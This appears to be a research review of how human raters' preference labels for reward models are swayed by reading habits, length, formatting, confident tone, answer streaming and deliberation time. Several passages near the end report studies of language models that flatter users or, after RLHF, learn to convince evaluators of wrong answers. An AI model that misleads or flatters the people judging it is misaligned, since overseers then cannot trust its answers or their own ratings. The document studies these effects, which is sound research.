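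Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that developers could use switching to give uncertain labels less weight, drop them or send them for a second opinion. The second opinion seems safest, because dropping uncertain labels changes what the Bradley-Terry model learns. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A, but only 40 are confident, and 30 of those 40 choose A. The score gap is 0.41 with all the labels and 1.10 with only the confident ones. The larger gap is an improvement if the uncertain raters were careless, but it exaggerates the difference if they were right that the images were about equally good. The experiment measured how confident people said they were, but didn't test whether they would make the same choice again.

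### Reading two answers

A rater can take in a picture quickly, but has to read an answer word by word and may not finish it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse movements instead of eye trackers to record how people read during comparisons. Participants saw a blurred prompt and two blurred answers, and had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three hundred people recruited online compared ten pairs each, which gave three judgments for each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

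In 54 percent of comparisons, participants re-read at least one part of the text. They returned to the answer they chose in 38 percent of comparisons and to the one they rejected in 25 percent. Among those who re-read anything, 74 percent returned to their chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check, and it resembles the end of a gaze cascade. People did not re-read more often when the answers were similar in meaning, perhaps because two answers can say much the same thing and still differ clearly in quality.

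Participants returned to the prompt in 26 percent of comparisons, about as often as they returned to the rejected answer. They also viewed a slightly larger share of the words in the prompt than in the answers (59 percent against 55). Although the paper says that participants rarely returned to the prompt, it would be more accurate to say that most read the request once and then relied on memory. That may be enough for "Write me a short poem", but a rater can easily forget one of five requirements in a longer prompt.

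Many raters did not finish reading the answers. The words they skipped were mostly toward the end, and they skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected, compared with 15.6 in the one they chose. They may have seen early that an answer was worse and stopped reading. They also had little reason to keep going, since they earned $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons.

A reward model scores the complete answer, even if the rater read only part of it. If an answer ends with a false claim that the rater never reached, the rater's label can still raise the answer's score. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers.

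Agreement between raters would not reveal the problem. Participants who agreed had viewed about the same share of the words as those who disagreed (58 percent against 57), and de Langis and colleagues infer that skimming does not necessarily make labels worse. But two people who both stop reading before the false claim can still agree. To find out how skimming affects labels, researchers would need answers with important errors near the end and a record of which raters read that far.

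Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something. Those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers, which happened in about 18 percent of cases. They also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. Re-reading seems to be a sign of care and repeated switching a sign of doubt, much as it was with the images.

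However, even careful raters can go back and forth over a close pair and then choose differently, so a developer who discarded the work of everyone who hesitated would lose many of the close pairs. The mouse method also affects how people read. Some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down, and people who must uncover each word may give up on a long answer sooner than people who can glance ahead.

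Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eye movements of 24 people reading answers from OpenAssistant Conversations, a public crowdsourced dataset. Each person judged two answers to each of 30 prompts. They read and rated the answers one at a time before choosing between them, so the recordings can't show a gaze cascade or any switching between answers.

People comparing images looked slightly longer at the one they chose. Here, readers spent more time and made more fixations per word on the rejected answers. The differences were small, with effect sizes of about 0.2. A long look at a word may mean that the reader is interested or that the sentence is confusing. Word length can't explain the result, because the preferred answers had longer words, which usually take more time to read. But the preferred answers were also longer overall, so people may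 have skimmed them more.

In this comparison, "preferred" refers to the preferences already recorded in the dataset, not the choices of the 24 people whose eyes Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tracked. The result describes how people read answers that others had liked or disliked. The researchers also used a computer model to predict reading times from the words alone. It too predicted longer times per word for the rejected answers, which suggests that some of the difference comes from the texts themselves. When they looked only at the answers that all three readers in a group had judged, the difference in human reading times remained, but the difference in predicted times was too small to be reliable.

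### Adding gaze to reward models

Collecting gaze data from every rater would be expensive, so some researchers have tried predicting it. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) used two existing models to predict how long a typical reader would look at each word, and fed these predictions into a reward model along with the text. One version placed the predictions before the text, and another added them to the numbers that represent each word. The researchers trained the reward models on human preferences in the usual way.

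They trained reward models on the OpenAssistant Conversations dataset and on HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset related to HelpSteer3. The table shows how often each model gave the preferred answer the higher score, first without predicted gaze and then with the most successful way of adding it. The last column shows how the models trained on OpenAssistant did on RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons.

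| Language model used | OpenAssistant | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% → 71.5% | 53.3% → 62.4% | 50.9% → 58.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% → 70.2% | 54.7% → 62.3% | 46.9% → 58.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% → 71.0% | 54.1% → 58.7% | 41.2% → 60.5% |

The paper reports these gains in relative terms, as more than 10 percent, and over 40 percent for Mistral on RewardBench. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 10 percentage points on the two datasets used for training. Several of the original reward models were also very weak. They did little better than chance on HelpSteer2, and two of them did worse than chance on RewardBench. The test sets contained only 416 and 364 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Picking the best of several versions also tends to inflate the result. Still, the improvement appeared with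 all three language models, so it is unlikely to be pure luck.

It is less clear that human attention contributed to the gains. The gaze predictors receive the same text as the reward model, so they can't add information about how a particular rater read it. They may help by marking words that are rare or hard to process, which a reward model might not learn to identify from only about 6,000 pairs. Any other measure of difficulty might work as well. Comparing predicted gaze with a simple list of word frequencies, or with random numbers fed in the same way, would help settle this. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also did not use their reward models to train a language model, so we don't know whether the gains would lead to better answers.

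*OASST-ETC Dataset* compares the time people spent on each word with language models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the processing of the others. Attention in Llama 3.1 before any training on human preferences generally matched reading times better than attention in a reward model built on it. Learning to predict people's choices does not seem to require attention that matches how people read.

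Real gaze could give a reward model information that isn't in the text, such as whether a rater hesitated between two answers or didn't finish reading one. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe two projects that used recorded gaze in training. One used it to build preference data for DPO, so that a model could learn to write with a particular sentiment, and the other added it to the DPO loss for judging whether sentences are grammatical. In the earlier work they review, however, the gaze was either synthetic or came from people reading one text at a time. They think replacing labels with gaze would be premature, because 68 percent accuracy is modest and a rater whose eyes have just shifted toward an answer is about to press the key anyway.

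## How length, format and fluency sway the judgment

A rater can see that an answer is long, or that it uses a numbered list, before reading it. Suppose a user asks how to make an omelet, and most raters choose the answer with numbered steps. They may value the numbers because they make the recipe easier to follow. They may take the numbers as a sign that the writer knows how to cook. Or the numbers may only draw their attention, so that they look at that answer first and for longer.

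If raters value numbered steps, a model that learns to number its steps gives them what they want. If they only take numbering as a sign of a good recipe, the model can number the steps of a bad recipe and earn the same reward. If numbering only draws their attention, the label reflects the layout of the screen more than the quality of either recipe.

Researchers can test whether a feature affects judgments by changing it while holding the content fixed. For example, they can show raters the same recipe with and without the numbers and ask which version is better. If 70 percent pick the numbered version, the numbers must have had some effect. All three explanations predict that result, so researchers need two more tests to separate them. They can tell raters that software added the numbers at random, and they can use a recipe so plainly bad that raters need no cue to judge it.

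| Why raters choose the list | If software added it at random | If the recipe is plainly bad |
|---|---|---|
| They value it | Advantage stays | Advantage stays |
| They take it as a cue | Advantage shrinks | Advantage shrinks |
| It draws the eye | Advantage stays | Advantage reverses |

The reversal follows from the attentional model's untested prediction that people tend to reject a bad option they have looked at for longer. The explanations can also be true together. If telling raters about the software lowers the share who choose the list from 70 to 60 percent, the score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41. That would suggest about half of the list's advantage came from what raters inferred about quality.

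### How a surface feature gets into the choice

Checking an answer takes far more effort than noticing its layout. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) looked for signs that crowdworkers take shortcuts to save effort. They asked 73 people to write reading-comprehension questions and recorded measures including how long each person took and how much text they copied from the passage. These measures correlated with people's scores on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Although the study involved writing questions, people comparing answers can take similar shortcuts.

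Psychologists describe several mechanisms by which a surface feature could influence a choice. One is salience, the degree to which a feature draws attention, whether or not it matters to quality. Salience depends on the surroundings, so one bold heading stands out in plain text but not among ten others.

Processing fluency is the felt ease of reading or perceiving something. People may notice that a text is easy to read without noticing why, and take that ease as evidence that the text is true. For example, "Beat the eggs until just combined" feels more reliable than a tangled sentence with the same advice. Fluency is partly a real merit because clear writing helps the reader, but a writer can state a false claim as clearly as a true one.

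In a halo effect, an overall impression spills over into judgments of particular qualities. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a similar effect when they included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated the misplaced answer lower than the answer beside it more than 97 percent of the time and correctly marked it as irrelevant. But they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

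The researchers suspect that the crowdworkers formed a first impression and let it influence their other ratings. Some may have understood "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer". Either way, a developer who asks for separate scores on accuracy, relevance and style can't assume the scores are independent.

When people compare two things, they match up the corresponding parts, a process called structural alignment. This makes a difference on a shared dimension easy to see and weigh. If one omelet recipe has five steps and the other has nine, the rater can compare the numbers directly. But if only one recipe warns that the pan's handle stays hot, the rater has nothing to compare the warning with and may give it less weight.

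Two answers almost always differ in length and usually in layout, so raters comparing them side by side will probably give these features more weight than a useful detail that only one answer has. Developers could test this with two recipes, only one of which includes a warning, by having some raters score each recipe alone and others choose between the two. If the prediction is right, the warning should count for more when raters see one recipe at a time.

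### The same content, longer or in a list

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, varied length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness one at a time while trying to keep the content fixed. A language model rewrote each answer to add a feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Raters compared the two rewritten versions with each other, since rewriting could have introduced other small differences from the original.

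For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. Lists had the clearest effect. Preference models chose the structured version in 89.5 percent of pairs, and people chose it about as often as the reward models did. Across all five features, however, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with the human choice and +0.36 with the choice of a strong reward model. For a feature that is simply present or absent, these correlations would mean that people chose the version with the feature roughly 44 percent of the time and the reward model roughly 68 percent.

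The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer had a list, it won 65.5 percent of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. But the link between jargon and winning was weaker in the controlled pairs than in the training data. We would expect this if technical terms tend to appear in better-informed answers, because the researchers had removed that advantage from the controlled pairs.

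It is hard to make an answer longer without adding content. In one of the paper's examples, a short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The "verbose" version is clumsier, but it also suggests jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. A rater may prefer it for the extra advice.

The instructions may also have affected the results. Raters had to pay close attention to both content and formatting and justify their choices in detail, so they probably thought about layout more than most raters do. Bharadwaj and colleagues also point out that isolating a feature can make it more salient. When two texts are otherwise almost identical, the rater has few other differences to judge by.

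For the same reason, the size of a format effect depends on how close the answers are. Suppose a list adds 0.8 to an answer's score. If the two answers are otherwise equal, the list raises that answer's chance of winning from 50 to 69 percent. If the answer would otherwise trail by 3, the list raises its chance only from 5 to 10 percent. Format can therefore decide many comparisons between two good models, but it rarely makes a terrible answer win.

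The length effect is large in everyday votes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analyzed compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. An answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival (one log unit longer) won 13.9 percentage points more often, which works out to about 10 points for an answer twice as long. The analysis accounts for which two models wrote the answers, so the effect isn't merely a result of better models writing more. But a model's longer answers may also contain more useful information than its shorter ones, and the analysis can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of length itself.

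### Confident answers

Hosking and colleagues also studied the effect of tone. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Other instructions were to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the answers, a second marked errors and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers themselves checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error. They don't claim their ratings were strictly unbiased, since they knew what the study was about.

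Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The crowdworkers distrusted cautious answers that were more accurate than usual. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in complex answers, but the crowdworkers' estimates of errors did not vary significantly with complexity.

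Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. It is unclear how much of this comes from tone. People may score an answer highly because it sounds confident, or hear confidence in an answer they already think is good. The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of answers that refused the request from 3.5 to 24 percent, and people dislike refusals for reasons other than tone. The finding about missed errors is stronger, because the researchers excluded refusals from it and had their own error counts for comparison. The study used models from 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

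### Familiar-looking pictures

In image comparisons, a familiar subject might sway raters in the same way. For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) made pairs in which the more typical-looking picture is wrong. One prompt describes a pond scene with some animal and a single small branch behind. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong.

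The two sets of pictures had almost identical average quality on two automatic measures, so sharper or more natural-looking images can't explain the results. Six people judged 900 pairs, and their judgments followed the prompt more closely than widely used automatic metrics did. The metrics often scored the typical but wrong picture at least as high as the correct one. All six people were researchers or had graduate training, so hurried crowdworkers might do worse.

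The experiment pits familiarity against a detail raters can check, such as the number, color or position of a minor object. It doesn't test vividness separately from fit to the prompt, so it doesn't show whether raters prefer a vivid picture to a duller one that fits equally well. That would be easier to test than the effect of length in text, because software can brighten an image's colors without changing what it shows.

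### What predicts choices in seven datasets

All of these experiments test features that researchers chose in advance. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead searched seven existing datasets for features that predict choices. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

They turned each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that described a typical difference using about four features from a fixed set of 32. They used a language model to describe each feature in words, based on pairs where that feature was strong. Finally, they used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

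The table gives some of the results in percentage points. Arena and HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data) appeared earlier in this report. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment held conversations about values, and the Reddit labels come from votes on comments.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
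| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| Reddit | A definitive answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Arena | Refusal of the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Help with a violent or illegal request | −14 |

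Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting predicted choices consistently across the datasets. Many other features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF, and a critical stance that emphasized harms helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. A developer who pools these datasets is therefore training one reward model on contradictory labels.

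On Arena, the features predicted choices almost as well as a trained reward model. They scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On HH-RLHF, the gap was much wider, at 0.587 against 0.789. The features describe only the two answers, not the question, although an answer usually makes clear what the question was.

The changes of sign may reflect differences in conversation topic rather than in the rater populations' tastes. PRISM's raters were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and a person who enjoys a joke about hot dogs might be offended by a joke about either of those. To compare the populations directly, researchers would have to show them the same pairs.

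Community Alignment provides better evidence that people differ, because many of its raters judged enough answers for Movva and colleagues to estimate their individual preferences. Most favored lists, but an estimated 18 percent favored paragraphs, and no other feature divided raters as much. This preference also varied with age, gender and education. The format that most raters prefer therefore makes answers worse for some people.

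Movva and colleagues caution that their features may not cause the choices they predict. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, but the examples suggest that raters rejected them for ignoring the question. One answer suggested renting or buying secondhand to a person who had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event. Hostility to environmental causes is an unlikely explanation, because 75 percent of the raters described themselves as politically center or left-leaning.

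### Screen position and delivery

Factors outside the answer, such as its position on the screen, can also influence a choice, but position had little visible effect on compar:IA. In the conversations Chen and colleagues used to check this, the left-hand answer won 50 percent of decisive votes (those that weren't ties) when the site delivered both answers in the usual way. It won 49 percent when both were stored answers that appeared almost at once. There were only 363 decisive votes across all conditions, so the check could have missed a small position effect.

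Randomizing the order removes most of the harm from a position effect. Suppose the better answer leads by 0.8 in log-odds, and raters add 0.5 to whichever answer is on the left. They choose the better answer 79 percent of the time when it is on the left and 57 percent when it is on the right. With a random order, the average is 68 percent, which implies a gap of 0.75, slightly less than the true 0.8. If one model's answers always appeared on the left, the full 0.5 would be added to that model's score.

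The way answers arrived had a much stronger effect. Chatbots normally stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. From March 2026, compar:IA stored recent answers to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site randomly chose whether to replay a stored answer or have the model write a new one. The designers meant replays to look like normal streaming, but the software cut the pauses short. A typical replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer.

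For any given prompt, replayed answers were 25.8 points less likely than new ones to win a decisive vote. Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms, and these texts won 57 percent of those votes when they streamed and 29 percent when they appeared at once. Visitors were 12 points more likely to tag the text as superficial when it was a replay, and 7 points more likely to tag it as incorrect. This could be another halo effect, or visitors may have picked these optional tags to justify a choice they had already made.

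The compar:IA designers expected faster answers to seem more fluent and reliable, but people rated them less favorably. There are two possible explanations. People may value work they can see (the "labor illusion"), or text may be easier to follow when it arrives gradually. Chen and colleagues suggest telling half of the readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If the penalty for faster answers shrinks in that group, people were using pace as a cue to effort.

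The normal thumbs-up rate was 5.6 percent. The rate for a replay was 3.0 percentage points lower when it appeared beside a streamed answer, but only 1.4 points lower beside another replay. As structural alignment suggests, a difference in delivery matters more when the rater can see both kinds together.

Once an answer had started streaming, taking longer did not detectably help it win votes. The researchers tested this using delays caused by busy servers, which have little to do with answer quality. The estimated effect of doubling the wait ranges from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. Doubling the wait also made visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23 percent. This effect can't be seen in the votes when both answers are slow.

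The replayed answers were mostly to short or frequently repeated prompts, such as a request for the capital of France, and the ten most common prompts accounted for 62 percent of the cases. The effect might differ for unusual questions. It should also largely disappear when an interface shows raters two stored answers at the same time. It is more of a concern when users compare answers live, because one answer may come from storage while the model is still writing the other.

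### Adjusting for style

One objection to much of this evidence is that longer and better-formatted answers often are better. A difficult question may need a long explanation, and a list can make a plan easier to use. One Community Alignment rater who wanted a scenic bike tour chose an answer because "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". That is a good reason, and a developer who treated the choice as a bias would be discarding a real preference.

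Style-adjusted scoring tries to keep the quality and remove the style. According to Chen and colleagues, public arenas already adjust for answer length. A simple version adds a term to the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A over B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ·(ℓ_A − ℓ_B) ).

Here ℓ is the logarithm of an answer's length, γ (gamma) is how much extra length helps, and s is the score that remains after removing the effect of length. The analyst estimates γ and the scores together from the votes, then ranks the models by s alone. Movva and colleagues used a similar term to hold length constant. An analyst can also add terms for headings, lists or bold text.

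Suppose model A beats model B in 56 percent of votes, a log-odds gap of 0.24, and A's answers are twice as long. If we take the compar:IA figure as a guide, doubling an answer's length raises its win rate from 50 percent to about 60 percent, a gap of 0.39. The adjusted gap is 0.24 − 0.39 = −0.15, so if the answers were equally long, B would rank above A, with 54 percent of votes.

But this treats the whole advantage of length as style. If half of it comes from useful information in the longer answers, the correction should be only about 0.20, and A stays slightly ahead with 51 percent. The votes fit both interpretations equally well. Adding more style terms doesn't solve this problem, because headings and lists can also help the reader. Leaving those terms out is also a problem, because Arena's visitors still favored formatted answers by 19 points after the adjustment for length.

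The formula also assumes that style has the same effect on every prompt and every rater. A list suits a bike route better than a letter of condolence, and about one in five raters in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists. An adjustment based on the average effect will remove too much of the style effect from some comparisons and too little from others.

A developer could have raters compare padded and unpadded versions of the same answers, estimate how much the padding alone affects their choices, and subtract only that effect. The estimate would still depend on whether the padding added any useful information, and it would include any pleasure raters take in length for its own sake.

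A correction that ignores what raters want can make a reward model agree with them less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model on extra pairs in which the answer with an added feature, such as jargon or a list, always lost. For jargon and vagueness, this brought the model's choices much closer to those of the human majority. For lists, disagreement with the majority rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, because the original model already chose lists about as often as people did.

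## What more thinking time changes

A rater choosing between two omelet recipes can click at once on the one they like, such as the one with numbered steps. They can also deliberate by checking whether the cooking time makes sense, comparing how easy the recipes are to follow, and asking whether their first impression was right. Deliberation takes time, but a rater can spend two minutes on a pair without questioning their first impression.

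Whether giving raters more time improves their labels depends on what they are judging and how they use the time. Most people assume that deliberation leads to better judgments. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, participants rated careful reasoners above quick ones, even when told that both had scored 95 percent on the same reasoning test. A developer who shares this assumption will want to slow raters down.

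### Two kinds of thinking

Dual-process theories divide thinking into intuition and reflection. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) describes intuition as fast, automatic and low in effort, and reflection as slow, controlled and high in effort. In the standard version of these theories, reflection overrides and corrects intuition.

*Dual-Process Theory of Thought and Inhibitory Control* describes belief bias as a conflict between intuitive and deliberate thinking. An example is the argument "All birds have wings. All crows have wings. Therefore, all crows are birds." The conclusion feels acceptable because it is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. A rater comparing two explanations could likewise reward bad reasoning because it reaches a familiar conclusion.

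People seem to deliberate more when their first answer feels wrong. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, participants rated how right their first answer to a problem felt and then had a chance to reconsider it. The less right it felt, the longer they spent rethinking. They spent about 20 seconds on answers they later changed and 11 seconds on answers they kept. If a wrong answer reads smoothly enough to feel right, a rater may never check it.

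Raters can also stop early to save effort. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. Survey respondents who satisfice may give the same answer to several questions in a row, answer at random or agree with every statement, according to the psychologist Jon Krosnick. A rater might always click the left-hand answer, or choose the first one that seems adequate.

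Malaviya and colleagues found that question writers who took more shortcuts wrote questions that simple models could more easily answer using known shortcuts of their own. Models trained on those writers' questions also did worse on other questions. The researchers could not find a simple way to predict when people would take shortcuts, even from the difficulty of the passage.

Raters are sometimes right to stop early. If one recipe calls for frying the eggs for an hour, the rater has no reason to study its formatting.

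### Quick choices and easy choices

Response times can't be used to sort labels into intuitive and deliberate ones. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) shows that people choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option, as in the drift-diffusion model, even if they use the same deliberate process for every choice.

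In one of their experiments, 25 people made 70 choices each about how to divide money between themselves and someone else. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds on average and generous ones 3.1, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred each option. The faster selfish choices therefore don't show that selfishness is intuitive. The selfish option was often the more attractive one, and participants took it 64 percent of the time.

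The researchers could also produce a difference in response times by selecting which trials to analyze. In an experiment on choices between $25 now and a larger sum later, people took about as long to choose either option. When the researchers kept only the trials in which $25 now was especially attractive, people chose it reliably faster than the later sum. The researchers also varied the payoffs in a game about contributing to a shared pot. Generous choices were faster, slower or no different in speed, depending on what a contribution earned.

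The same thing could happen with comparison labels. If many pairs in a dataset contain a good list and a bad paragraph, raters will choose lists faster than paragraphs, however carefully they think. If the paragraphs were good and the lists bad, raters would choose paragraphs faster.

Supporters of dual-process theory accept much of this criticism but think it applies to fewer theories than it seems to. In their reply, also titled *Rethinking fast and slow* (2016), Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues point out that many such theories never required a fast answer to be intuitive or an intuitive answer to be wrong. In some versions, people start to deliberate when they notice a conflict between two possible answers. For example, participants might read that Paul belongs to a group that is 99.5 percent nurses, but that he fits the stereotype of a doctor. In one experiment, people took about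 five seconds longer to give the stereotypical answer when it conflicted with the percentages.

A single process could also explain that delay, since conflict makes a choice harder. More extreme percentages slowed people who followed the stereotype but made no difference to people who followed the numbers, which Pennycook and colleagues think favors their view. Either way, a developer can't tell from response time alone whether a rater deliberated. A developer would learn more by randomly assigning raters to different time limits or instructions and comparing their labels.

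### When raters can check the answer

Extra thought should help most when there is an error to find, but even then, time alone may do little. The Cognitive Reflection Test is a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy on this test among 391 people.

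People who take longer may be working harder or may be stuck, so experiments that control the thinking conditions give better evidence. In a preregistered online experiment with 1,748 people, a forced delay had no detectable benefit on a similar test. Asking people to justify their answers improved their scores, as did brief training on common biases.

Raters also need the ability to use the extra time. A rater who can't read Python won't find a bug in a program by looking at it for another five minutes. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* reports that people with higher intelligence scores were faster on simple problems but spent longer on hard ones before reaching correct solutions.

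Early research on RLHF showed that raters who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer can favor one that agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed Anthropic's early preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. In a separate test, people usually preferred a correct reply to a well-written one that supported a user's misconception, but they did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

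Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often without getting more answers right. The share of wrong answers people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Everyone worked under a time limit, so we can't tell how many of these errors extra time would have prevented.

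The models in both studies are now old, but the preference for agreeable answers has appeared in newer work. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. People rated the flattering replies as better, although those replies left them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Thinking harder about such a reply might not help much, because the user still hears only one side of the conflict.

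### When it is a matter of taste

Asking people for reasons may make their judgments worse on questions of taste. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 college students to judge brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than students who only tasted the jams. In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither.

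The researchers think looking for reasons harms people's choices by leading them to rely on criteria that don't matter much, while rating many attributes harms them by making the options seem more alike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that people tend to pick attributes that sound like plausible causes of their reaction, such as the colors in a painting, and overlook others that affected them more. A rater who must explain a choice between two poems about goldfish may mention the rhymes because they are easy to describe, then choose the poem that rhymes better.

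The 1993 study measured people's own satisfaction, so it avoids the objection that experts are a poor standard for taste because people needn't like the same jam as experts. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analyzed their reasons were less happy with it a few weeks later.

These experiments are old and fairly small, and research on related effects has had mixed results. *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Dewey's review of a 2023 book by Ben Newell and David Shanks, reports their argument that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails to replicate. That is a reason to doubt that gut feelings have special powers, but it is weaker evidence against the jam result, which only requires that people are bad at explaining their tastes.

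Verbal overshadowing, in which describing a face makes it harder to recognize, is more closely related to the jam result. In the original experiment, people who described a bank robber were 25 percent worse at picking him out of a lineup. Later studies suggested a much smaller effect, according to *Registered Replication Report* (2014), a large project that repeated the experiment. Schooler (2014) noticed that participants in the project's first study described the robber right after the video, instead of 20 minutes later, just before the lineup. The effect was stronger when the teams restored the original timing. None of these studies replicates the jam experiment, so the size of its effect is still uncertain. But when raters write their reasons may matter too.

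The reasons people give are also imperfect evidence of how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people did not notice what had influenced them. They argued that people explain their choices with theories about what would plausibly cause such a choice. But the more recent *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* cites evidence that people's confidence often matches how good their choices are, so they may be aware of some of what influenced those choices. The written rationale in a preference dataset could be an accurate report or a reasonable guess, and the two will often look the same.

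### Lawyers with and without a checklist

Judging legal work involves both checkable facts and taste. Lawyers can check whether a memo cites the right section of a contract, but they also disagree about which argument is most persuasive. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used legal work to test whether a more analytical form of judgment gives better results than a simple comparison.

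They took 30 tasks from a private benchmark built by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks included drafting a closing checklist and finding weaknesses in a motion. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each task at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. They set the level through the prompt, which specified how deep, precise, complete, clear, decisive and nuanced the answer should be, so the intended order did not depend on either way of judging.

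The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. They compared the three answers two at a time on half of their tasks, and on the other half they scored each answer with a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. Answers gained points for merits such as covering a required issue and lost points for faults such as invented facts. In all, the lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

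| Result | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Guessing would give 50 percent in the first row, so a single comparison was only moderately reliable. The pooled result is much better because errors tend to cancel out. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons on each task. If each comparison had an independent 66.9 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right about 93 percent of the time. Pooling did not make the rubrics reliable, because the average rubric score often put the levels in the wrong order.

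The rubrics failed mostly because they didn't distinguish between the answers. On about three-quarters of the criteria, answers from different levels received the same score. When the scores differed, the answer from the higher level scored better only slightly more often. Excellent answers scored higher than intermediate ones on 14.1 percent of all criterion comparisons and lower on 10.5 percent. Rating many attributes also made the options seem more alike in the jam researchers' second experiment.

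This is evidence that more analysis doesn't always make a better label. The lawyers who used a rubric spent more than twice as long on each judgment and had an expert's list of what to look for, yet they did worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers may be easier than placing one on a scale, and that a checklist can miss qualities such as persuasive force. The lawyers' fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because eight language models also recovered the intended order better through comparisons.

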